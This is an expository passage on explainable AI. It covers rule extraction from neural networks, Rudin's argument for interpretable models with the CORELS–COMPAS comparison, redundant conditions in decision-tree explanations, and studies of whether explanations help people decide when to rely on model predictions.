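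Zhou calls these two projects rule extraction *using* neural networks and rule extraction *for* neural networks. He recommends dropping fidelity from the criteria when the aim is a readable classifier, and dropping accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) extends the argument to explainable AI in general and agrees that there is no coherent compromise between the two aims.

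Bewley is mainly interested in agents, models that choose one action after another, such as a program that drives a simulated car. A small disagreement between the copy and the original matters more for agents, because one different action leads to a different situation, where the copy may have no good example to follow. In one experiment, he fitted decision trees to the behaviour of driving programs. The largest trees had fidelity scores above 99.9 per cent on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

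Zhou is right that a researcher has to decide which measure to optimise, but he slightly overstates his case in calling accuracy useless for understanding a network. A rule set C could also disagree with the lender's network twice, both times by correcting one of the network's errors. Its fidelity would be 0.98, the same as A's, but it would show the analyst only eight of the ten errors. Someone looking for faults should therefore check fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong, which requires the true labels.

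Overall agreement can hide failures on rare classes too. Diederich extracted rules from a classifier that had found a particular emotional tone in only 8 of 120 news articles. When he tested the rules by cross-validation, on articles held out from the learning, they disagreed with the classifier just 13.3 per cent of the time but missed practically all the articles with the tone. A rule that always answered "no" would have agreed with the classifier on 112 of the 120 articles, or 93 per cent.

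### The length of an exact rule set

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents a decompositional method for extracting rules that never disagree with the network. It works on networks whose inputs are all categories, such as "red" or "yellow", so numerical inputs must first be divided into bands.

NN2Rules relies on a property of the rectified linear unit, a common hidden unit that outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Under conditions that determine whether the unit is on or off, its output is a linear formula. NN2Rules finds those conditions for each unit in the first layer, carries the conditions and formulas forward to the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. Lal and Mithal give a small example of a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour and size. The weights aren't informative at a glance, but the method reduces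 them to two rules: the tomato is ripe if it is red and medium-sized, or if it is red and big.

The rule sets are much longer on real data. Lal and Mithal trained networks with just nine hidden units, in layers of six and three. For Adult Income, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to cover the network's positive predictions. Writing a separate rule for every distinct positive case in the training data would have taken only 1,793. 12,802 rules are too many to read, so translating even this tiny network exactly did not make it readable. Some of the length comes from the algorithm, which makes every rule list features in a fixed order and so breaks up rules that could have been shorter. But the underlying problem is also hard, and Diederich cites a proof that finding the shortest equivalent rule set for a trained network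 is computationally intractable in the worst case.

Lal and Mithal pruned their rules to those that applied to at least one training example. This cut the rule set for the Adult Income data to 553 rules, which still agreed with the network on 99.2 per cent of test cases and on 98.2 per cent of the cases the network got wrong. On a dataset about nursery school admissions, the pruned rules had an overall fidelity of 98.5 per cent but matched only 53.1 per cent of the network's errors. On a dataset about whether cars were acceptable to buyers, overall fidelity was 94.5 per cent, and the rules matched 53.8 per cent of the errors.

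Those last results rest on few errors, about 32 in the nursery school data and 13 in the car data, judging by the reported fractions. They still show why a high fidelity score isn't enough for debugging. Lal and Mithal expected methods that rely on training data to explain test errors poorly, and their own pruning relies on training data. A simplified TREPAN, which made no extra queries, matched 87.5 per cent of the errors on the nursery data, well above the pruned rules, but only 38.5 per cent on the car data.

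### Rules for a single prediction

A refused applicant has no use for 553 rules, let alone 12,802, but a method that explains a single prediction doesn't have to describe the rest of the model.

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ask whether people can predict what a model will do. They distinguish coverage, how often people think they can predict it, from precision, how accurate those predictions are, and also consider the effort involved. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes their later method in full. The method searches for a rule, called an anchor, that keeps a prediction the same when other features change.

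For an anchor *A* that explains the model's output *f(x)* for an input *x*, the two quantities are:

precision = Pr[*f(z)* = *f(x)*, given that *z* satisfies *A*]

coverage = Pr[*z* satisfies *A*]

Here *z* is another input, drawn from some chosen distribution. Suppose the applicant's anchor is "income below $3,000 and a missed payment in the past year". The program generates 1,000 applicants who fit this description and runs the lender's black box on them. If the black box refuses 970, the estimated precision is 0.97. If 12 of every 100 applicants fit the description, coverage is 0.12. Adding a condition, say "and no savings", might raise precision to 0.99, but the rule would cover fewer people.

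The user sets the precision an anchor must reach, and the algorithm searches for a rule that meets it with high probability. The algorithm needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any black box. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw no explanation or a linear one, which gives each feature a weight. A rule helps because it shows readers when it applies, whereas readers of a list of weights have to guess how far the weights carry over to the next case.

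According to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, anchors need a lot of sampling, and the program has to divide continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. If the user demands very high precision, the search may find no usable rule. The result also depends on where the samples come from. A rule with a precision of 0.97 among realistic applicants might be much less precise among unusual ones, and the applicant can't tell from the rule which group the program sampled.

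A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set of features *S* is sufficient for the output *f(x)* if *f(z)* = *f(x)* for every possible input *z* that has the same values as *x* on *S*. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one of its values breaks the guarantee. This guarantee is stronger than an anchor's, which allows some exceptions among the sampled cases.

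The three rules for Craven's small network all have this property. All three apply to an applicant with a steady income, savings, a long-held job and no missed payment, so her approval has three different minimal sufficient reasons. One leaves out her payment record, another her job, and the third her savings. All three are correct and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so whoever shows her only one chooses which facts about her seem to matter.

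The guarantee also covers combinations of features that no real applicant could have. Ruling out these impossible cases may require extra conditions, so a sufficient reason can be longer than she would need in practice.

Proving the guarantee is difficult once a network has hidden units. Gallant fixed the inputs named in the rule, let the others take any allowed value, and worked out the range of possible values for each unit in turn. If every value in the final range gives the same class, the rule is valid. This test never accepts an invalid rule, but it can reject a valid one because it treats hidden units as independent of each other. Suppose one hidden unit outputs 1 when the applicant has a telephone and 0 otherwise, and a second does the opposite. Their sum is always 1, but the range calculation allows anything from 0 to 2. The program may then add an unnecessary condition about the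 telephone, so the reason it reports is no longer minimal.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* narrows the ranges with validity interval analysis. This method uses linear programming, a technique for optimising under constraints, to pass limits backwards from the output as well as forwards from the inputs. Craven notes that it confirms rules Gallant's test would reject, but still treats the units in a layer as independent and so often produces rules that are too specific.

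### Larger networks

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found 81 distinct methods, most of them suited to networks with few layers. They classify 78 as global and only three as local, though the local count is a little low because they list anchors with the global methods. Research on rule extraction flourished in the 1990s, declined afterwards, and picked up again as interest in interpretability grew.

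Some newer methods handle deeper networks. DeepRED fits decision trees to the units in every layer, then merges the results into rules about the inputs, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of layers. REM-D saves time and memory by merging rules as soon as it produces them, and ECLAIRE was designed to avoid the exponential growth.

In 2026 the field still used the three classes from 1995, and decompositional methods still followed the network closely but required heavy computation. Even networks trained to respect logical constraints were hard to turn back into readable rules, because training had spread the logic across many numbers. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, large language models have no known interpretable equivalent. For these models, a rule about a single prediction is a more realistic aim than a complete rule set.

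Faster algorithms won't help if the inputs mean nothing to a reader. An applicant recognises income and missed payments, but a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be useless to her even if it were short and perfectly faithful. Tree-View, a method in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem by building its decision tree from factors it finds inside the network instead of from the raw inputs. Somebody then has to work out what each factor stands for, and a wrong name would make a faithful rule misleading.

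## Is a model made of rules better than an explained black box?

Rule extraction tries to recover readable rules from a black box, but the rules are often long or don't fully match the black box's behavior. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that anyone making important decisions about people should train a readable model from the start instead. Rudin is mainly concerned with criminal justice and healthcare, but also includes any situation in which engineers need to troubleshoot a model.

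### Rudin's argument

By an "explanation" Rudin means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. Her argument has three premises:

1. If the second model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, because the readable copy could make the decisions.
2. If it doesn't always match, some of its explanations are wrong. At 90 per cent agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who can't tell which one can't trust the explanations or the black box.
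3. A readable model is often just as accurate, so giving up the black box often costs nothing.

The first premise holds for a readable copy of the whole model, such as a TREPAN tree. It doesn't hold for every exact copy, since the rule set that NN2Rules extracted from a tiny network was still too long to read. It also doesn't hold for local explanations, because a counterfactual can be exactly right about one applicant and the lender would still need its model for everyone else.

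The second premise is slightly too strong, because a user can run both models on the same applicant and see whether their outputs agree. But the user can't tell from this whether the models agree for the same reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear, and may be related to race only through age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could then be wrong about COMPAS in the same way that the postcode rule was wrong about the lender's black box. Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS to find out, because the company that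 owns it keeps it secret. Rudin would prefer to call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions".

She also has practical objections to COMPAS. It ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and she suspects many judges don't know this. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. That is a good argument for using fewer inputs, but a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

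The third premise contradicts a common belief that more accurate models are less interpretable. DARPA illustrated this belief with a chart in its call for research on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. She limits the claim of equal accuracy mostly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. On such data, she says, short rule lists and logistic regression often do about as well as neural networks.

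### How CORELS finds the best list

A fair test of the third premise requires the best readable model. Most programs that learn rules are greedy, meaning that they choose the rule that looks best at each step and don't go back. If the resulting list is inaccurate, nobody can tell whether a better one exists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presents CORELS, an algorithm that returns a rule list with a proof that no other list scores better. Rudin was a co-author.

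CORELS gives each list *d* a score, and lower is better:

*R(d)* = *ℓ(d)* + *λK*

Here *ℓ(d)* is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and *λ* is a penalty for each rule. With *λ* = 0.005, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point.

The program first prepares a set of possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". It then builds rule lists one condition at a time. Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the training cases that reach it and satisfy its condition.

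In a rule list, the first rule that applies determines the prediction, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. CORELS uses this to calculate a lower bound on the score of every list that starts with the same *K* rules. If those rules misclassify a share *ℓₚ* of all the cases, the bound is *ℓₚ* + *λK*.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 0.33, so that it scores 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. CORELS then tries two other rules that together already misclassify 34 per cent of the cases. Any list that begins with these two will score at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so the program can discard all such lists without checking them.

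Further bounds remove more candidates:

- Each rule must classify at least a share *λ* of the cases correctly, or the list would score better without it.
- When the same conditions appear in several orders, the program needs to extend only the best order.
- When people with identical recorded features had different outcomes, every possible model must get some of them wrong. CORELS can count those errors before it has chosen any rules for them.

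The third of these bounds made the most difference on data about reoffending. CORELS usually finished in about a minute, but without this bound it ran for more than two hours and hit its memory limit before completing the proof.

In one comparison on the same data, CORELS examined about 28 million beginnings of lists, which would take 36 seconds on a laptop. Checking every list of up to five rules would mean examining 25 billion, which would take nine hours and still wouldn't rule out a better, longer list. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

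The proof of optimality shows that the list has the best score on the training data for the chosen penalty, among lists made from the prepared conditions. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases, and a different penalty may produce a different list. The proof still helps someone choosing between kinds of model, because if the best short list does badly, they know the cause is the conditions or the limit on length, not a poor search.

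### The comparison with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on ProPublica's data about people in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. After removing incomplete records they had 6,907 people, 46 per cent of whom faced a new charge within two years. CORELS found this list for predicting who would:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
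2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

To measure accuracy, the team divided the data into ten parts. They trained CORELS on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The ten resulting rule lists were nearly the same as the one above. In most, the second rule covered ages 21 to 22, and some had an extra rule for ages 23 to 25.

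The lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, with a mean test accuracy of 0.665 against 0.660. The difference amounts to three or four people in a test set of about 690, and is much smaller than the variation between folds (standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.019). Eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed no statistically significant advantage either. A list that used only age and prior offences was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

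For this prediction, a questionnaire with more than 130 inputs and a secret formula did no better than three rules that a judge could apply from memory. Angelino and colleagues conclude that the value of COMPAS scores is unclear, which goes further than their results support. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, but the comparison counted 5 and above as yes and anything lower as no. A court might use the finer distinctions. The team also trained CORELS on people from the same county to predict this exact outcome, but used the COMPAS scores as they were.

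The two models were equally accurate, but neither was good. Both were wrong about one person in three, and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54 per cent of the time. Both also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black people than for white people, although the CORELS lists don't use race. Black people in the data were on average younger and had longer criminal records (4.4 crimes against 2.6), which may account for some of the gap. Anyone can see from the rule list that its predictions depend on age and prior offences, and argue about whether they should.

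The experiment tests only Rudin's third premise. It compares a readable model with a black box, and nobody in it received a post hoc explanation. Experiments with people would be needed to find out whether judges would decide better with the list than with an explained COMPAS score.

Models can also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't show. On a second problem, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked, logistic regression and two other methods caught more of the weapons than CORELS did but also raised more false alarms. Which model is better depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

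### Large models and wrong ones

Biecek and Samek call the division between transparent models and black boxes "false and harmful", so they would object to describing any of these models as transparent. They argue that models become hard to read as they grow. That is a weak objection to a list of three rules, but they add that real applications often involve hundreds or thousands of variables.

Rudin also says the number of parts matters, at least for structured data, and cites the psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. CORELS's penalty also favors models with fewer parts. The two sides disagree mostly about whether models this small are good enough for real problems, which has to be settled case by case.

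The recidivism list supports Biecek and Samek's other objection, that a transparent model can still be wrong or biased. The list is easy to read, but its predictions are wrong a third of the time. Reading it wouldn't reveal that error rate or show that the errors fall unevenly on black and white defendants. Both findings required data on what happened to thousands of people. Biecek and Samek conclude that analysts should use explanation methods to examine readable models as well as black boxes.

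That recommendation is compatible with preferring readable models. A reader of the recidivism list can see that it ignores the current charge and work out exactly what changing a threshold would do. Neither is possible with COMPAS. Readability makes some faults easier to find, but the model still needs testing.

### Conditions that make no difference

Even a small tree can give a poor explanation of a single decision. A tree's output is usually explained by listing the conditions along the path that the case followed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, compared such explanations with minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of feature values that guarantee an output and would no longer do so if any value were removed. They found that the paths often contained unnecessary conditions.

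Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady income and a clean payment record. Let *x₁* stand for a steady income, *x₂* for a guarantor and *x₃* for a clean record, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender approves if *x₂* = 1, or if *x₁* = 1 and *x₃* = 1. A decision tree that starts with income could apply this policy as follows:

- If *x₁* = 0, check for a guarantor. Approve if *x₂* = 1 and refuse if *x₂* = 0.
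- If *x₁* = 1, check for a guarantor. Approve if *x₂* = 1. If *x₂* = 0, check the payment record, then approve if *x₃* = 1 and refuse if *x₃* = 0.

An applicant who has no steady income but has a guarantor follows the path *x₁* = 0, *x₂* = 1. The path includes both facts, but the guarantor alone is enough for approval. Worse, saying she was approved because she had no steady income and had a guarantor makes it sound as if the lack of income helped.

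Starting the tree with the guarantor would shorten her explanation to one condition. But the explanation for an applicant with no guarantor, a steady income and a clean record would then include all three facts, when the last two are enough for approval. No order of questions solves the problem for everybody. Some applicants qualify in both ways, and a tree sends each applicant down a single path.

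Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that however many features there are, a path may cite all of them when one would be enough. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundant paths. Making a tree as small as possible doesn't prevent redundancy. One of their examples is a tree for classifying tic-tac-toe boards, taken from a 2019 paper on optimal sparse trees that Rudin co-wrote. One path cites five squares, with player X holding the two right-hand corners but not the centre or the left-hand corners. X holding the two right-hand corners is enough to guarantee the prediction.

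*No silver bullet* measured how common this is, using trees and rule lists that standard programs had learned from public datasets. Some predictions had no needless conditions, while for others a program could remove 80 per cent or more of the conditions. On the worst dataset for one tree-learning program, about 60 per cent of an explanation's conditions were needless on average. For rule lists, the worst average was about 50 per cent. These figures don't describe a typical dataset, but they came from models that people normally regard as self-explanatory.

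Another difficulty with rule lists is that a rule's conditions may not be enough to explain its output. In one of the CORELS lists for weapon searches, a rule predicts "yes" when police report a suspicious object, and a later rule predicts "no" for stops at a housing authority location. A correct explanation of that "no" has to mention both the location and the fact that police reported no suspicious object, because if they had reported one, the earlier rule would have applied.

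The recidivism list avoids this problem for its "yes" predictions, since no earlier rule predicts "no". The order of the rules still affects which reason a person sees. A man of 19 with five prior offences matches the first rule, so the reason he sees is his age and sex, although his record alone would have led to the same prediction under the third rule. Both reasons are correct, but he would probably find one easier to accept.

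It can also be hard to work out how to change a rule list's output. A person can do this quickly for a list of three rules, but *No silver bullet* proves that deciding whether any change to the inputs would alter a list's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every long list.

### The reply, and a dispute about method

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, answer the redundancy objection from the side of interpretable models. Rudin is again one of the team. They keep the tree's predictions but discard its order of questions. Their program collects all the paths that lead to "yes", joins them with "or", and simplifies the result as far as possible. It does the same for "no". For the lender's tree, the three paths to approval reduce to the original policy:

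*x₂* or (*x₁* and *x₃*)

The explanation now has one condition for the applicant with a guarantor and two for the applicant without a guarantor. McTavish and colleagues prove that the simplified formula makes the same predictions as the tree and that its explanations contain no needless conditions. The lender can also use the formula to decide some cases with missing information. If the lender doesn't know whether an applicant has a steady income, it can't get past the first question in the original tree, but it can use the formula to approve her if she has a guarantor.

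Their experiments show that a path can be arbitrary. For the recidivism data, they found an average of 12,785 decision trees that scored close to the best, but only 2,135 distinct sets of predictions, so many of the trees reached the same predictions by different paths. Choosing a different one of these trees could therefore change a defendant's explanation without changing any prediction.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept McTavish and colleagues' aim but criticise their method, which can take exponential time to simplify a whole tree. In a family of trees they construct, one with 61 features and 183 nodes has more than a billion minimal reasons for the same prediction. Their own algorithms find a short explanation, or check whether two trees always agree, without listing all these reasons, in time that grows only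 polynomially with the size of the tree. McTavish and colleagues had noted that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves, so the dispute matters less for the small models that Rudin recommends.

Both sides now accept that a decision tree's path is not always a good explanation and that a program should shorten it. This weakens Rudin's claim that interpretable models provide their own explanations, but her case for using them still holds, because the program analyses the model itself and gives an exact answer. In the experiments for *No silver bullet*, removing the needless conditions took a small fraction of a second per case. Getting an equally exact reason from a neural network is much harder, as the work on rule extraction showed.

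A condition that wasn't needed for a decision can still be useful to know about. The lender's tree did check for a steady income before it checked for a guarantor. The applicant only needs to know which fact secured her approval, but an engineer tracing a fault may want the whole path, just as MYCIN's programmers wanted to see which rules had run.

### Where small models keep up

The evidence that rule-based models can match the accuracy of black boxes is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features and noisy outcomes. McTavish and colleagues cite earlier studies in which carefully optimised single trees approached the accuracy of ensembles, large collections of trees that are often the most accurate models for tabular data. They also cite work showing that simpler trees become competitive when outcomes are noisy. A single tree may still be slightly less accurate than an ensemble,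 and how much that matters depends on how serious an error would be.

Noise helps to explain the COMPAS result. If two people have the same age, sex and record, and only one of them reoffends, no classifier that uses just those facts can get both right. A more complicated model can't remove such errors, and may fit chance patterns in the training data. More informative inputs could help, but the additional questions in COMPAS didn't produce higher accuracy in Broward County.

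The search for a good small model also has limits. On one of the New York datasets, lowering the penalty from 0.04 to 0.0025 allowed longer lists and increased CORELS's average running time from under a second to about 27 minutes. Angelino and colleagues also warn that CORELS could have difficulty proving a list optimal when many relevant features are closely correlated.

Developers of large language models can't currently follow Rudin's 2018 advice to use interpretable models. In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues concede that large language models have no known interpretable equivalent, though this doesn't prove that none can exist.

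Images are a partial exception. Rudin argued in 2018 that designers could build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, although she said interpretability is much harder to define for images. CORELS can't classify images interpretably by itself, because it needs features that mean something to a reader, and individual pixels don't. Angelino and colleagues suggest using it as the last stage, after other classifiers have identified the parts of an image. The final rule might then be "if the animal has hooves and stripes, label it a zebra". Anyone could read that rule, but it would still rely on a black box to detect the stripes.

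## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a prediction?

When a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default, a loan officer can accept the prediction or overrule it. Ideally she accepts the correct predictions and overrules the wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and overruling a correct one is under-reliance.

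Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. An officer who accepts every prediction makes 80 correct decisions. If she overrules 20 predictions at random, about 16 of them will be correct, and she will make only about 68 correct decisions. She can beat the model only if more than half of the predictions she overrules are wrong, so an explanation has to help her find the wrong ones.

Asking people whether they trust a model doesn't measure whether explanations help them decide when to rely on its predictions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and people's behaviour doesn't always match their attitudes. Questionnaires are still common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of user studies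 whose questionnaires asked mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. But a user can be satisfied with an explanation of a wrong prediction. The same caution applies to the 1980 survey of physicians.

The usual definition of appropriate reliance penalises sensible decisions that turn out badly, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argued in a 2023 blog post and the discussion below it. If the model is 90 per cent likely to be right about an applicant, and the officer's own guess is less reliable, she should accept the prediction. If the prediction then proves wrong, most studies would count her decision as over-reliance. The measure can still show whether explanations helped when every group in an experiment sees the same cases, because the bad luck affects them all. It is less useful for judging how far people fall short of the best possible decisions.

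### The right comparison

An experiment can easily make explanations look more useful than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) re-examined studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with a model's help. But the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its predictions.

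A full test needs results for a person alone, the model alone, a person who sees the prediction, and a person who sees both the prediction and an explanation. Only a comparison of the last two shows what the explanation adds. The result for the model alone shows whether it is worth involving a person, although law or ethics sometimes requires a human decision anyway.

### Visible models and highlighted words

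Supporters of simple models often assume that people will make better use of a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its prediction. The two models gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

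People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also said they were more confident in it. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, although following it would have made them more accurate.

Both models priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms too high, because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's numbers corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and the same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. Being able to predict a model is evidently different from noticing when it is wrong, so the earlier finding that anchors help people predict a black box doesn't show that anchors would improve their decisions.

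Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, a percentage indicating how likely the answer was to be right. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

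On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the model's confidence. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen for book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the model's mistakes. Highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than automatic ones, so poor highlights were probably not the main problem.

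### Trials with clinicians

Both experiments tested members of the public on low-stakes tasks. Nicolson and colleagues instead asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each clinician judged 65 images, first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation showed parts of training images that the model had matched to parts of the new image. The model used these matches in its calculation, and the four shown accounted for about 80 per cent of its reasoning on average.

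| | Person alone | Model alone | Person with prediction | Person with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews: accuracy (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 89% (with confidence) | 88% |
| Fetal age: average error (Nicolson and colleagues) | 23.5 days | 9.4 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' error by a third. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and the model alone remained more accurate than the clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than the clinician's own first estimate, and didn't when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them. The difference was not significant, though the clinicians' confidence rose significantly.

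The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may also have affected the results. The task was slightly artificial, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye.

Individual clinicians differed widely from these averages. With explanations, one clinician's error fell by 7.1 days and their agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent. Another's error rose by 4.4 days, and that clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Nothing the team knew beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit.

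Other studies show how much wrong advice can harm expert decisions. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 per cent when the advice was correct and fell by 7 per cent when it was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. The 9.1-point fall reflects both the biased predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

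### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

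Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that most of these experiments had given people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.3), though the 95 per cent interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

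Feedback might help people decide when to rely on a prediction, because a loan officer who never learns which borrowers defaulted can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case, and the participants outperformed the model, but they did just as well without explanations. In lending, feedback may also take years, and a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

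A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). The researchers call this result exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways and they didn't correct for testing many factors. The result also doesn't show that people got better at rejecting wrong answers, since accepting more advice from a strong model would also improve their results.

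### Why people still accept wrong predictions

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. At these rates, if the AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, people would make about 64 good decisions without explanations and 67 with them, because they would accept more advice and most of it would be right. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

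More persuasive explanations don't solve this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral explanations with persuasive ones written by a language model. Among people who saw only the prediction, 30 per cent were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. Expertise may give people some protection against relying on wrong predictions. In the experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

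An explanation can also give people too much to read. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants in their fourth experiment a note that certain apartments were unusual, the difference between people who could and couldn't see the model's numbers almost disappeared. This suggests the numbers had distracted people from the extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features with their numbers made the least accurate price estimates of anyone with a model.

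Many explanations contain no information about whether the prediction is wrong. If the lender's rule is to refuse anyone with an income below $3,000 and a recent missed payment, the officer sees the same rule for refused applicants who would have repaid as for those who would have defaulted. She can tell them apart only if she knows something else about them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two user studies to estimate how much useful information explanations added to what people already knew. They added very little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which is unsurprising if they only highlighted words people could already read. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, a task people do badly alone.

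### When an answer is cheap to check

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) draws on a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues to argue that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant because of a missed payment in March. If the explanation links to the bank record, the officer can see within seconds that the payment arrived on time. A heat map over 200 features would be harder for her to check. The MYCIN trace likewise made checking easy for a doctor who had answered a question wrongly.

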